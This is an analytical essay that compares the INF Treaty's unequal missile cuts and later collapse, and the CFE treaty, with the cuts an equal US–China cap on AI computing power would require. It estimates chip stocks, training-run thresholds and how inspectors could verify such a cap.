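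Even a complete ban leaves the problem of finding hidden missiles and recognising them as banned. American officials thought a complete ban on production made inspectors at the factory gates unnecessary, until they learned about the SS-25. The later dispute over a Russian cruise missile was also about whether the weapon was a banned type, which a limit of zero does not settle.

The treaty's transition period suggests that a limit above zero is easier to check when the limited items must stay in listed places. While the two countries still had missiles, they could keep them only in listed areas and facilities, or in transit between them for up to 25 days. A missile anywhere else was a violation, no matter how few its owner had left. So the limit was zero across most of both countries from the start, and inspectors had to count missiles only in the listed places.

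Within those places, a limit above zero requires an accurate first count and a record of everything that later enters or leaves. If the first count misses 20 missiles, every later total may be 20 too low, even if the later records are perfect.

A cap on AI computing power would almost certainly be above zero, because neither country would give up all its chips. The plan by Scher and his colleagues resembles the treaty's transition rules, since it would require all but very small groups of chips to be in monitored facilities. A large undeclared group would then be a violation by itself, but inspectors would still have to keep track of the chips inside the monitored facilities.

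## Whether the unequal cuts helped to end the treaty

The unequal cuts probably did little to end the INF Treaty. Some Soviet officers resented them at the time, but by the 2000s Russian leaders mostly complained about the ban itself, which bound Russia and the United States while other countries were free to build the same missiles.

### Three Russian complaints

Russian critics have objected to three different features of the treaty, often in the same speech.

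| Complaint | When it cost Moscow something |
|---|---|
| Moscow destroyed more missiles | Mostly from 1988 to 1991 |
| The ban exempted missiles on ships and aircraft, where the United States was stronger | For as long as the American lead lasted |
| Other countries near Russia could still build the banned missiles | For as long as the treaty lasted, and more with each new missile force |

The first complaint was about numbers, and it came from some of Gorbachev's own officers in 1987. Akhromeyev and Kornienko were still attacking the decision to give up the Oka missile in their 1992 memoir. According to General Starodubov, Akhromeyev had otherwise seen an advantage in nuclear cuts, because the Soviet Union had larger conventional forces. That advantage disappeared when the Warsaw Pact and then the Soviet Union broke up in 1991.

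President Vladimir Putin made the complaint about exempt missiles in Sochi in October 2017. Ryan, in *After the INF Treaty* (2017), quotes him as saying that the United States had air- and sea-launched missiles in 1987 and the Soviet Union did not, so that the treaty amounted to "unilateral disarmament". He was exaggerating, since Soviet bombers were carrying nuclear cruise missiles by the mid-1980s. But the United States was well ahead at sea, and the treaty did not limit that lead. Putin then said that Russia now had such missiles too. It had fired one type, the ship-launched Kalibr, at targets in Syria. By his own account, Russia had largely made up the disadvantage by the time he complained.

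The most persistent complaint was about other countries. At a security conference in Munich on 10 February 2007, Putin listed North Korea, South Korea, India, Iran, Pakistan and Israel as countries that had missiles of the banned ranges. He said that only Russia and the United States had to do without them. A few days earlier his defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, had called scrapping the whole class the "gravest mistake", because such missiles "would be quite useful for us". Neither man mentioned China in these remarks, but Ulrich Kühn, writing in *The INF Treaty of 1987* (2021), edited by Gassert, Geiger and Wentker, thinks Ivanov was hinting at it.

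The geography supports their argument. Missiles with ranges below 5,500 kilometres could reach Russia from several of these countries but could not reach the American mainland from any of them. An identical ban therefore put Russia at a greater disadvantage than the United States. Soviet negotiators had made much the same argument about equal numbers in the early 1980s.

In October 2007 Putin proposed extending the ban to every country. Washington at first supported the idea, and the two governments issued a joint statement at the United Nations that month. In February 2008 the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, outlined a treaty whose members would stop making and testing the missiles and destroy those they had by an agreed date. American officials then objected that one set of rules would not suit every region.

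Bohlen and colleagues found few signs that Russia tried hard to persuade the countries concerned. Persuading them would have been difficult because, by the researchers' count, nine other countries had ground-launched ballistic missiles of the banned ranges in January 2012, and for most of them these were their most important missiles.

Russia may also have been using the treaty to put pressure on Washington over missile defence. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted defences against long-range missiles, in 2002. It then planned to put ten interceptors in Poland and a radar in the Czech Republic. Four days after Putin's Munich speech, the chief of the Russian General Staff, Yuri Baluyevsky, said the plan would upset the strategic balance. Bohlen and colleagues report that analysts saw Russia's talk of leaving the INF Treaty as an attempt to turn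 Europeans against the interceptors. As late as May 2012, Baluyevsky's successor ruled out leaving the INF Treaty.

### The 9M729 missile and the American withdrawal

By then, according to American intelligence, Russia was already testing a banned missile. The State Department made the accusation public in July 2014 but did not identify the missile as the 9M729, a ground-launched cruise missile, until late 2017. Officials told Ryan that they had withheld the name to protect their intelligence sources.

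According to the Arms Control Association, Daniel Coats, the American director of national intelligence, said in November 2018 that Russia had developed the 9M729 by testing it in two ways. Russia had fired it from a fixed launcher to a range of more than 500 kilometres, which the treaty allowed for naval and air-launched missiles, and from a mobile launcher to less than 500 kilometres. Either test could pass as legal by itself, but together they helped Russia develop a missile that could fly a banned distance from a truck. If Coats was right, Russia had used the exemption that Putin said favoured the United States to hide a ground-launched missile.

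Russia at first denied that the missile existed. It later acknowledged the missile but denied that it could fly the banned distance or had done so in a test. Inspectors could not settle the matter because the right to inspect had ended in May 2001. In late 2016 the treaty's commission for such disputes met for the first time since 2003, without result. By February 2017, according to a New York Times report that Ryan cites, Russia had two battalions of the missile with about four launchers each. That would be about eight launchers, compared with the 825 that the Soviet Union had destroyed.

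Moscow made three counter-charges, which Ryan, a retired US Army general, examined in detail.

| Russian charge | American answer or defence | Ryan's view |
|---|---|---|
| Armed drones are cruise missiles under the treaty's definition | The treaty bans missiles, and a drone is an aircraft that returns | Russia is wrong |
| Rockets used as targets in missile defence tests are banned missiles | The treaty allows booster rockets for such purposes | The treaty allows only existing types of booster, and some of these were new, so Washington should review them |
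| The Mk-41 launcher at a missile defence site in Romania could fire Tomahawk cruise missiles | The launcher on land lacks the necessary software and equipment | The treaty bans the launcher separately from its equipment, so Washington should alter it visibly and permanently |

The charge about the launcher was the most serious. Navy ships use the Mk-41 to fire both interceptors and Tomahawks, and the treaty's drafters had not expected anyone to put one on land. Ryan still judged the two countries' conduct differently because, if the press reports were accurate, Russia had tested and deployed a banned weapon, while the United States had an untested capability it had not intended to create. In August 2019, about two weeks after leaving the treaty, the United States fired a Tomahawk from a land-based Mk-41. The Pentagon said the test system differed from the one in Romania, but the test made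 the Russian concern easier to understand.

President Donald Trump announced on 20 October 2018 that the United States would leave the treaty, citing Russia's violation and China's missiles. In December, NATO's foreign ministers supported the finding that Russia had broken the treaty. The United States and Russia suspended their obligations in February 2019, and the American withdrawal took effect that August.

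China had never been a party to the treaty, and its missiles had troubled some Americans for years. John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser in 2018, had argued in 2011 that the United States should leave the treaty unless it could also cover China, Iran and North Korea. Oliver Bange, also writing in the volume edited by Gassert and colleagues, credits China with 200 older and 150 newer missile systems with ranges between 1,500 and 4,000 kilometres, enough to reach the American base on Guam. The day after the withdrawal, the US defence secretary, Mark Esper, said he wanted to put conventional missiles of the ranges the treaty had banned in Asia soon.

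Washington could have responded to the 9M729 without leaving the treaty. In early 2018 the Pentagon proposed a response that the treaty allowed, a new sea-launched nuclear missile, and offered to reconsider it if Russia complied. That would have pressured Russia, but it would not have freed the United States to deploy ground-launched missiles against China. Russia's violation gave Washington its legal reason to leave, and China's missiles probably made leaving more attractive.

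### From moratorium to new deployments

After the American withdrawal, Russia declared a moratorium on deploying missiles in the banned ranges and asked NATO to do the same. NATO refused because it believed Russia had already deployed the 9M729.

In December 2021 Russia offered different terms in a draft agreement with the United States. Neither country would put such missiles outside its own territory, or anywhere at home from which they could hit the other. The clause, quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*, had the same wording for both countries but would have affected them very differently. The United States would have had to keep its missiles out of Europe and Asia, while Russia could have kept missiles at home that could hit Berlin and Tokyo but not American territory. The draft protected the two signatories and left out America's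 allies, as the Soviet definition of a strategic weapon had done in 1969.

Russia ended the moratorium on 4 August 2025. Its foreign ministry said the conditions for keeping it had disappeared, according to the state news agency TASS. The ministry blamed Western moves to create "destabilising missile capabilities" near Russia (Novaya Gazeta Europe, *Russia lifts moratorium on deployment of intermediate- and shorter-range missiles*, 2025). It pointed in particular to American plans to station two systems in Germany from 2026 (Millennium Post, *Russia says it no longer will abide by its self-imposed moratorium*, 2025). These were Typhon, a ground launcher for Tomahawks and other missiles, and Dark Eagle, a hypersonic missile. The United States had also sent a Typhon launcher to the Philippines in April 2024.

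Russia had a new ballistic missile of its own by then, the Oreshnik. In November 2024 Russia fired one at a factory in Dnipro, Ukraine, carrying 36 inert projectiles instead of explosive warheads. In *Possible Oreshnik Deployment in Belarus*, Lewis (2025) writes that the missile can carry up to six nuclear warheads and probably has a range of about 3,500 kilometres. He and two colleagues used satellite images to identify a former airfield in eastern Belarus as its likely base.

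In September 2026 Ukraine's military intelligence said that a Russian brigade equipped with Oreshnik missiles was in Belarus, as Terajima reported in *Russian missile brigade equipped with Oreshniks deployed in Belarus* (2026). Ukraine is at war with Russia and has reasons to stress the threat, but Belarus does not dispute that it hosts the missile. Its foreign minister called the deployment a forced response to the militarisation of EU countries, according to Lenta.ru's *Размещение «Орешника» в Белоруссии* (2026).

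The American deployment in Germany, by contrast, has not gone ahead. In May 2026 Trump announced he would reduce US forces there, which observers took as the end of the plan for a missile battalion. ntv's *Streichen USA "Tomahawks" für Deutschland aus Rücksicht auf Moskau?* (2026) cites a media report that the Pentagon feared provoking Russia. In July the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said Germany would buy Tomahawks instead, and government sources said it would also get Typhon launchers (*Germany to buy US Tomahawks in shift toward own long-range capability*, Defense News, 2026). The first missile may not arrive until 2031, according to internal documents described in Großwald's *Pistorius and Hegseth Sign a Statement of Intent on US Arms Production* (2026). The INF Treaty would not have bound Germany, but it would have stopped the United States from making the launchers.

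### Would equal cuts have saved the treaty?

If the Soviet Union had owned only 846 banned missiles in 1987, the same number as the United States destroyed, its officers would have had less to resent. But Putin could have given the same speech in Munich in 2007, because Russia's neighbours would still have been building missiles that Russia could not have, and Washington would still have been planning its interceptors in Poland.

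If the cuts had been just as unequal but other countries had joined the ban in the 1990s, Putin would have lost his main argument and Trump would have lost one of his two reasons for leaving. This comparison is speculative, but it suggests that which countries belonged to the treaty mattered more than how many missiles each side had destroyed.

The timing supports the same conclusion. A government that could not bear a cut would probably resist while making it. The Soviet Union finished its cuts on schedule in 1991, and Russia kept to the ban through the 1990s, when it was at its weakest. Coats said that Russia had probably begun to develop the 9M729 by the mid-2000s, more than a decade after the last SS-20 was destroyed and about when Russian officials began to talk of leaving the treaty.

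Leaving the treaty could not bring back the destroyed missiles, most of which would have been too old to use by 2014. It could only free Russia to build new ones. The United States, which had made the smaller cut, was the first country to withdraw.

The unequal cut may still have weakened the treaty by making it look illegitimate. Putin's phrase "unilateral disarmament" appeals to the belief that Gorbachev gave away too much, and a government that regards a treaty as a past leader's mistake may find it easier to break. The loss of the Oka also left the army with a gap, but Russia was able to fill it within the rules with the Iskander, a missile with a declared range just below the limit. Nobody outside the Russian government knows how much the old resentment influenced its decision to build the 9M729.

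Russia had also lost the advantage in conventional forces that Moscow had in 1987. Bohlen and colleagues judged that by 2012 NATO's conventional forces were more than a match for Russia's, and that Russia was now the side relying on nuclear weapons. They doubted that it needed ground-launched missiles, because it already had hundreds of nuclear bombs and air- and sea-launched missiles. Russia's leaders evidently saw more use for ground-launched missiles. A truck-mounted launcher is cheaper than a warship and easier to hide, and a conventional missile with the range covered by the treaty can hit airfields and ports far behind a front line.

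The ban was in force for 31 years. It outlasted the Soviet Union and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and stayed in force through two large expansions of NATO. If the unequal cuts were a design flaw, they took decades to have any effect.

### The treaty on conventional forces in Europe

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which NATO and Warsaw Pact countries signed in Paris on 19 November 1990, also combined equal ceilings with unequal cuts. It limited each alliance to 20,000 tanks, 20,000 artillery pieces, 30,000 armoured vehicles, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 helicopters between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. No single country could have more than about a third of the two alliances' combined limit, which for tanks meant roughly 13,300.

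The Soviet Union had about 20,700 tanks in the area when it signed, so it had to give up more than a third of them. Before signing, it had also moved thousands of weapons east of the Urals, where the limits did not apply. Soviet generals resisted the cut almost at once by transferring some army units to the navy and claiming that the treaty no longer covered their equipment. Moscow backed down in June 1991, and by the end of 1995 the members had destroyed more than 50,000 weapons. The size of the cut did cause trouble, but it came early and the two sides resolved it.

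The continuing limits caused more lasting disputes. The treaty assumed two opposing alliances, but the Warsaw Pact dissolved within a year of the signing and its former members began joining NATO in 1999. The treaty also limited how many weapons Russia could keep in parts of its own territory, including the area near Chechnya, where it was fighting a war. The members relaxed these limits in 1996. In 1999 they signed a revised treaty that replaced the alliance ceilings with national ones, but NATO countries would not ratify it until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova.

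Russia suspended its participation in December 2007 and left the treaty's consultative group in March 2015. It formally withdrew on 7 November 2023, and the NATO members suspended the treaty in response.

Moscow turned against both treaties in 2007, which suggests that its worsening relations with the West were a common cause. Better-designed treaties might not have survived that either. Still, in both cases Russia made the larger cut and later objected mainly to the limits that remained. Japan had also objected to the Washington Naval Treaty's continuing limit on its fleet.

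The continuing ban was therefore less durable than the one-time cut. Soviet leaders could calculate what they would lose from the cut before they signed, and the loss stopped growing once they had made it. The losses from a permanent ban were unpredictable because they depended on which weapons other countries would build and how strong Russia's own army would be decades later. When those things changed, neither treaty had a working way to adjust the limits. Extending the missile ban required the consent of countries that wanted to keep their missiles, and the revised CFE treaty never entered into force.

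## What an equal compute cap would take from each side

An agreement to cap AI computing power would put the United States in roughly the position the Soviet Union held in 1987. The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, so any equal limit low enough to require cuts would take more from the United States. China would mostly lose future growth. How much it would lose depends on how many advanced chips it could otherwise have made or bought.

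### How much compute each country has

The newest estimates, from *Geopolitics of AI* by the research group Epoch AI, put 72 per cent of all AI compute delivered since 2022 in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself. The estimates rely mainly on customs records, which cover most of the supply because factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). The American share is still rising, and reached 78 per cent of the compute added in the first half of 2026.

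Those figures count chips by location, and a count by owner gives China a smaller share. Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent, by Epoch AI's count.

Smuggling accounts for part of the difference between 5 and 10 per cent, because the ownership figures leave out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of all the compute there, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Much of the evidence consists of interviews, sales contracts and photographs that journalists collected, and Epoch AI thinks some chips probably appear in it twice.

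Neither count shows who uses the chips, because companies can rent them remotely, as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out. Chinese developers have rented American compute in data centres in other countries. A US rule of late 2026 closed that route, according to *Recursive Self-Denial*, a study of the export controls by the research firm Rhodium Group. Negotiators of a cap would have to choose how to count. An American company's data centre in Malaysia would count against the American ceiling if they counted by owner, but not by location.

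Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses Epoch AI's ownership data but measures compute in gigawatts of electric power, which roughly doubles China's share.

| What is counted | China's share of the world total |
|---|---|
| Computing power owned by Chinese companies, without smuggled chips | just over 5% |
| Computing power located in China | about 10% |
| Electric power of Chinese-owned AI chips | about 11% |
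| Performance of AI supercomputers located in China, early 2025 | 15% |
| Number of AI chips located in China | about 18% |

All of these shares may be too low. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat Epoch AI's figures for Chinese computing clusters as a lower bound, because Epoch counts only verified systems and China discloses little. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* found so much variation in its own estimate that it urged Washington to make cloud companies identify their customers.

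Calculating the actual cuts requires converting the shares into amounts. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how governments could enforce AI agreements, cites an Epoch AI total of 20.2 million chips, with 1.12 million attributed to China. The study calls these chips, but China's 5.5 per cent of the total matches its share of computing power by owner and is far below its share of physical chips. The unit is therefore probably the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one H100 chip.

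If so, the location shares of 72 and 10 per cent mean that at the end of 2025 the United States had about 14.5 million H100-equivalents and China about 2 million. The Chinese figure fits the smuggling estimate, since 660,000 is about a third of 2 million.

### Production and growth

China cannot yet make enough chips to close the gap. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the leading Chinese producer, to make less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory chips, that share could fall to around 1 per cent by 2028.

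An AI chip needs fast memory beside its processor, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much of this memory as Huawei in 2028. It also expects Nvidia to get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte, which would give Nvidia an overall advantage of about 99 to one. Huawei's memory shortage is easing, since the memory gap in 2026 is 73 to one, but Nvidia's chips are improving faster than Huawei's. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia.

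Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the world's total AI computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 in a year. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents, as much as China's whole stock at the end of 2025.

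### Four designs in round numbers

Suppose the United States has 80 units of compute and China has 10. As with the missiles, each country's present cut is its stock minus the ceiling.

| Design | American cut | Chinese cut | What each has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common ceiling of 40 | 40 | 0 | 40 and 10 |
| Common ceiling of 5 | 75 | 5 | 5 and 5 |
| Equal cuts of 50 per cent | 40 | 5 | 40 and 5 |
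| Freeze at present levels | 0 | 0 | 80 and 10 |
| Common limit per training run | 0 | 0 | 80 and 10 |

Any common ceiling between 10 and 80 units would require cuts only from the United States. Below 10, China would have to cut as well, but the United States would still give up 70 units more than China.

Equal percentage cuts at any level reduce both countries' computing power. The United States gives up eight times as many units as China and still has eight times as many afterwards, so the rule preserves American superiority while treating the countries equally by percentage.

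A freeze requires no cuts from either side at first. But if the United States would otherwise have grown from 80 units to 200 and China from 10 to 50, the United States would forgo 120 units and China 40. The American loss is larger, but the freeze would keep China at an eighth of the American total when it would otherwise have reached a quarter.

A limit per training run lets both countries keep their hardware, so the formula has to apply to runs. If the largest American run takes 80 units of computing and the largest Chinese one takes 10, a limit of 40 halves the American run and does not affect the Chinese one. A limit of 5 cuts the American run by 94 per cent and the Chinese run by 50 per cent. Both developers could then use the spare chips for more runs of the permitted size, or to serve customers.

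### The same designs with the estimated stocks

The next table uses the estimates of 14.5 million H100-equivalents in the United States and 2 million in China.

| Design | American cut | Chinese cut | US–China ratio afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common ceiling of 10 million | 4.5 million (31%) | 0 | 5 to 1 |
| Common ceiling of 2 million | 12.5 million (86%) | 0 | 1 to 1 |
| Common ceiling of 1 million | 13.5 million (93%) | 1 million (50%) | 1 to 1 |
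| Equal cuts of 50 per cent | 7.3 million (50%) | 1 million (50%) | 7 to 1 |
| Freeze at present levels | 0 | 0 | 7 to 1 |

The lower ceilings would be severe. Colossus 2, which SpaceX owns in Tennessee, is the largest AI data centre in the world and has about 1.16 million H100-equivalents, judging by Epoch AI's comparison of it with a Chinese site. Under a ceiling of 2 million H100-equivalents, the United States could keep Colossus 2 and enough chips for one smaller site. Under a ceiling of 1 million, it could not keep all of Colossus 2.

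Whether China has to cut at all could depend on how its chips are counted. Under a ceiling of 1.5 million H100-equivalents, China would have to give up about 500,000 if chips are counted by location. By ownership it has only 1.12 million, so it could add 380,000. Most of the difference between the two counts is smuggled chips, whose existence Beijing might not want to confirm.

How much a freeze would take from China is harder to estimate, because it depends on what would have happened without one. Rhodium Group compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, and projects the ratio under two American policies. The first lets Chinese firms rent compute through large American cloud companies, and the second enforces strict controls on rental, smuggling and sales.

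| American policy | Ratio in 2027 | Ratio in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly | Ratio in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rental through American companies | 7 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

A freeze at 7 to 1 would hurt China if it could otherwise have reached 3 to 1, but would protect it from falling further behind if strict controls would have left it at 17 to 1. In three of Rhodium's four projections for 2030, China has a chance to narrow the gap, which a freeze would take away. Rhodium expects American policy to end up somewhere between the policies that would lead to 3 to 1 and 17 to 1.

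### Limits on the size of a training run

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for verifying or enforcing AI agreements. Four of them set a limit on training, and the plan by Scher and colleagues sets the lowest. The other three are Al Ramiah and colleagues' "pause button" for AI development, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre.

| Proposal | Banned above | Monitored or licensed above |
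|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | no threshold |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP |
| Aguirre | 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP |

The highest ban threshold is a thousand times the lowest. The plan by Scher and colleagues also sets a separate limit of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP for further training of a finished model, because otherwise a developer could keep improving an existing model.

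Few developers publish the size of their largest training runs. China's DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train, and Scher and colleagues estimate about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> for an American model of 2025, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. A ban on runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would have stopped both models, but a ban above 10<sup>25</sup> would have allowed them. The largest runs in both countries since then have probably been much bigger.

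The hardware is a better guide to what each country could do now. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2. The table assumes that an H100 has the same useful speed as before and that a single run uses the whole site.

| Site | Time to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | Largest run in 90 days |
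|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | half an hour | 5 hours | 20 days | 4.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP |
| Horinger | 7 hours | 3 days | 9 months | 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |

If developers spend about three months on a run, a ban on runs above 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP would cut the largest possible run at Colossus 2 by 78 per cent and would not affect Horinger. A ban on runs above 10<sup>25</sup> would cut the largest run at Colossus 2 by 99.8 per cent and the largest at Horinger by 97 per cent. At 10<sup>24</sup>, the cut would exceed 99 per cent at both sites. The percentages become more equal as the limit falls, just as a missile limit of zero meant the same percentage cut for both superpowers.

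These figures are the most the sites could do, and neither owner is necessarily planning such a run. A Chinese developer might also combine several sites or rent a larger one abroad. But with present hardware, a ban at 10<sup>27</sup> would mainly restrict American companies, while one at 10<sup>24</sup> or 10<sup>25</sup> would restrict developers in both countries.

Two of the proposals also limit processing speed. Miotti and colleagues set the maximum at 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP a second, or about 10,000 H100s, and Aguirre sets it at 10<sup>20</sup>, or about 100,000. If the limits applied to whole sites, Colossus 2 and Horinger would both exceed the lower one, but only Colossus 2 would exceed the higher one. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, which would exceed the higher limit too.

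### How chip relief changes the result

A common ceiling also gives each country a right to build up to it. If the ceiling were 14.5 million H100-equivalents, the American level at the end of 2025, neither country would have to cut anything. The United States would have to stop increasing its total computing power, while China could expand to seven times what it has now. In 1987 Washington claimed a similar right to match Soviet shorter-range missiles.

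Washington could have used its right quickly by converting Pershing IIs. China could not use a right to grow as quickly while it depended on Huawei's output for chips, so the value of that right would depend on how far chip export controls were eased.

The United States has already eased its export controls somewhat. In January 2026 it began to consider licences for selling China chips as powerful as the Nvidia H200. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the rule could allow up to one million chips. An H200 has more memory than an H100 but does arithmetic at about the same speed, so one million of them would raise China's stock from 2 million H100-equivalents to 3 million. If China bought that many every year and made none itself, it would need more than 12 years to reach a ceiling of 14.5 million.

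Larger sales would shorten that considerably. Three million H200s in one year would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. Better chips would have a similar effect. With a ban on all American chip exports and no smuggling, the United States would obtain 31 times as much new compute as China in 2026, the Institute for Progress estimates. Sales of the B30A, a chip from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, would cut that advantage to less than four times. This estimate covers only compute added in one year, so the gap between total stocks would close more slowly.

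In the round-number illustration, a ceiling of 40 cuts the United States from 80 units to 40 and leaves China at 10. If China can make only enough chips to reach 15, the United States keeps an advantage of almost three to one. With enough chip relief, China reaches 40 and the advantage disappears. The present US cut is 40 units in both cases, so the formula does not capture this difference.

If an American company rented out chips that it owned and kept in the United States, they would count against the American ceiling by either method, even if every customer was Chinese. China could then use more compute than its ceiling allowed, and the United States would have less for its own companies. But the US government could cut off Chinese customers' access at any time, which it could not do with chips that American companies had already sold to China.

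### Where the missile arithmetic stops working

The formula treats all units as identical and each side's stock as fixed on the day of the count. Neither assumption was quite true of missiles, and both are much less true of chips.

Any ceiling above zero requires an accurate first count, which would be hard to get for chips. The high and low estimates of smuggled chips in China differ by 1.3 million H100-equivalents, more than either country could keep under a ceiling of 1 million. A hidden stock of that size would matter little compared with the present American total, but it could exceed everything the United States had left under a very low ceiling.

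Chips also have civilian uses, and most AI compute probably does not go to the companies that develop the most advanced models, according to Epoch AI. A cap on total compute would therefore take chips from many firms that were doing nothing the agreement was meant to prevent. Washington would have to decide how much each company gave up and whether to pay them. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, a cut of 12.5 million H100-equivalents would remove about $390 billion worth of chips. The figure may be lower, because newer chips provide the same computing power for less money. A limit on training runs would avoid most of this loss by leaving the chips available for other work.

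Chips vary in quality far more than missiles of a single type do. China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips but only 10 per cent of the computing power, because many of its chips are slower. A cap on the number of chips would let the United States keep its best ones and scrap the rest. It would also encourage both countries to replace old chips with faster ones, much as a limit on missiles encourages countries to put more warheads on each.

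A ceiling on electric power would disadvantage China in a different way. Horinger needs 170 megawatts for 81,000 H100-equivalents, or about 2.1 kilowatts each. Koopmanschap and Barten assume about 1 kilowatt for each H100 in an ordinary data centre. From the same power, a country using Huawei's current chips would get roughly half as much computing power as one using H100s.

Even computing power is an imperfect unit for a cap, because it measures only arithmetic speed. When an AI system works through a long task for a user, its speed also depends heavily on memory and the connections between chips. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for such work grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold. A cap on computing power alone would not have covered much of that growth.

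If better algorithms keep cutting the FLOP needed for training by a factor of three each year, then in less than two years China's 2 million H100-equivalents could train a model that would now require the whole American stock. American developers would benefit too, so the balance between the countries need not change, though it might if one side improved faster. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee that Chinese developers have found algorithms that use limited compute more efficiently. A shortage of chips gives them a strong reason to look for more such algorithms.

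Perhaps the most practical difficulty is how fast compute grows. The INF Treaty entered into force about six months after it was signed, and missile stocks changed only slightly in that time. If American compute kept growing by a factor of 2.6 a year, it would rise from 14.5 million H100-equivalents to about 23 million in six months. The cut required by a ceiling of 10 million would grow from 4.5 million to 13 million before the agreement took effect.

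A freeze would have a similar problem, because each country would want to install as many chips as possible before the date of the count. The United States gets most of the new supply, so delay would usually favour it. Negotiators could set the date in the past, but then they would have to work out what each country had owned on that date.

### What inspectors could count

New chips are the easiest to count. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. In the worst case, governments could stop production. China's own factories would need inspection too, but only three of the eight proposals include inspecting chip factories.

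Existing chips are harder to account for. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips in its data to the companies that own them, but it has identified data centres holding only 15 per cent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace most of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for. An error of that size would equal about 7 per cent of the American stock and half of the Chinese stock.

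Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. In one test, a program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts, which is enough power for about 10,000 H100s. It missed all four smaller sites. A site with 1,000 H100s uses the same type of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container. Electricity records have a similar limit, since many factories and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power.

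These results assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a government were trying to, Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out a hidden facility with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. They add that the 10-megawatt figure rests on one study and that intelligence agencies may do better.

| Hidden site | Time to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
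| 1,000 H100s | 23 days | 8 months | 63 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 2 days | 23 days | 6 years |
| 100,000 H100s | 6 hours | 2 days | 8 months |

After locating a data centre, inspectors still need to know what its chips are doing. Seven of the eight proposals include inspectors at the site. Some add cameras, measurements of power use and network traffic, or devices on the chips themselves. Inspectors could also repeat part of a declared training run to check that it gives the same result. Koopmanschap and Barten expect such methods to work at known sites, because inspectors who remained in doubt could have the power cut off. Koopmanschap and Barten do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, which was the central problem for the INF inspectors.

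A ceiling on total compute requires a full count of both countries' chips, while a limit on training runs requires inspectors to find every site large enough to break it. A ban on training runs above 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP would be much easier to check than one at 10<sup>24</sup>, because a hidden site would need about 100,000 H100s and most of a year to break it. But at present the higher limit would restrict mainly American companies. The lower limit would restrict both countries almost equally, but a site too small for satellites to recognise could break it in less than a month.

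## Whether Washington or Beijing could accept the larger share

As of early December 2026, the United States and China are not negotiating a cap on AI computing power, and neither government seems ready to accept the larger share of the cuts. In 1987 the Soviet Union had more missiles and also feared what the United States would build without a treaty. With AI, those two conditions are split between the two countries. The United States has about seven times as much compute as China and would have to cut more, while China has more reason to fear the other side's growth.

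### What the two governments have agreed

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, and a few days later China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold official talks on AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would work on best practices to keep AI models away from "nonstate actors", according to the Brookings Institution commentary *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026).

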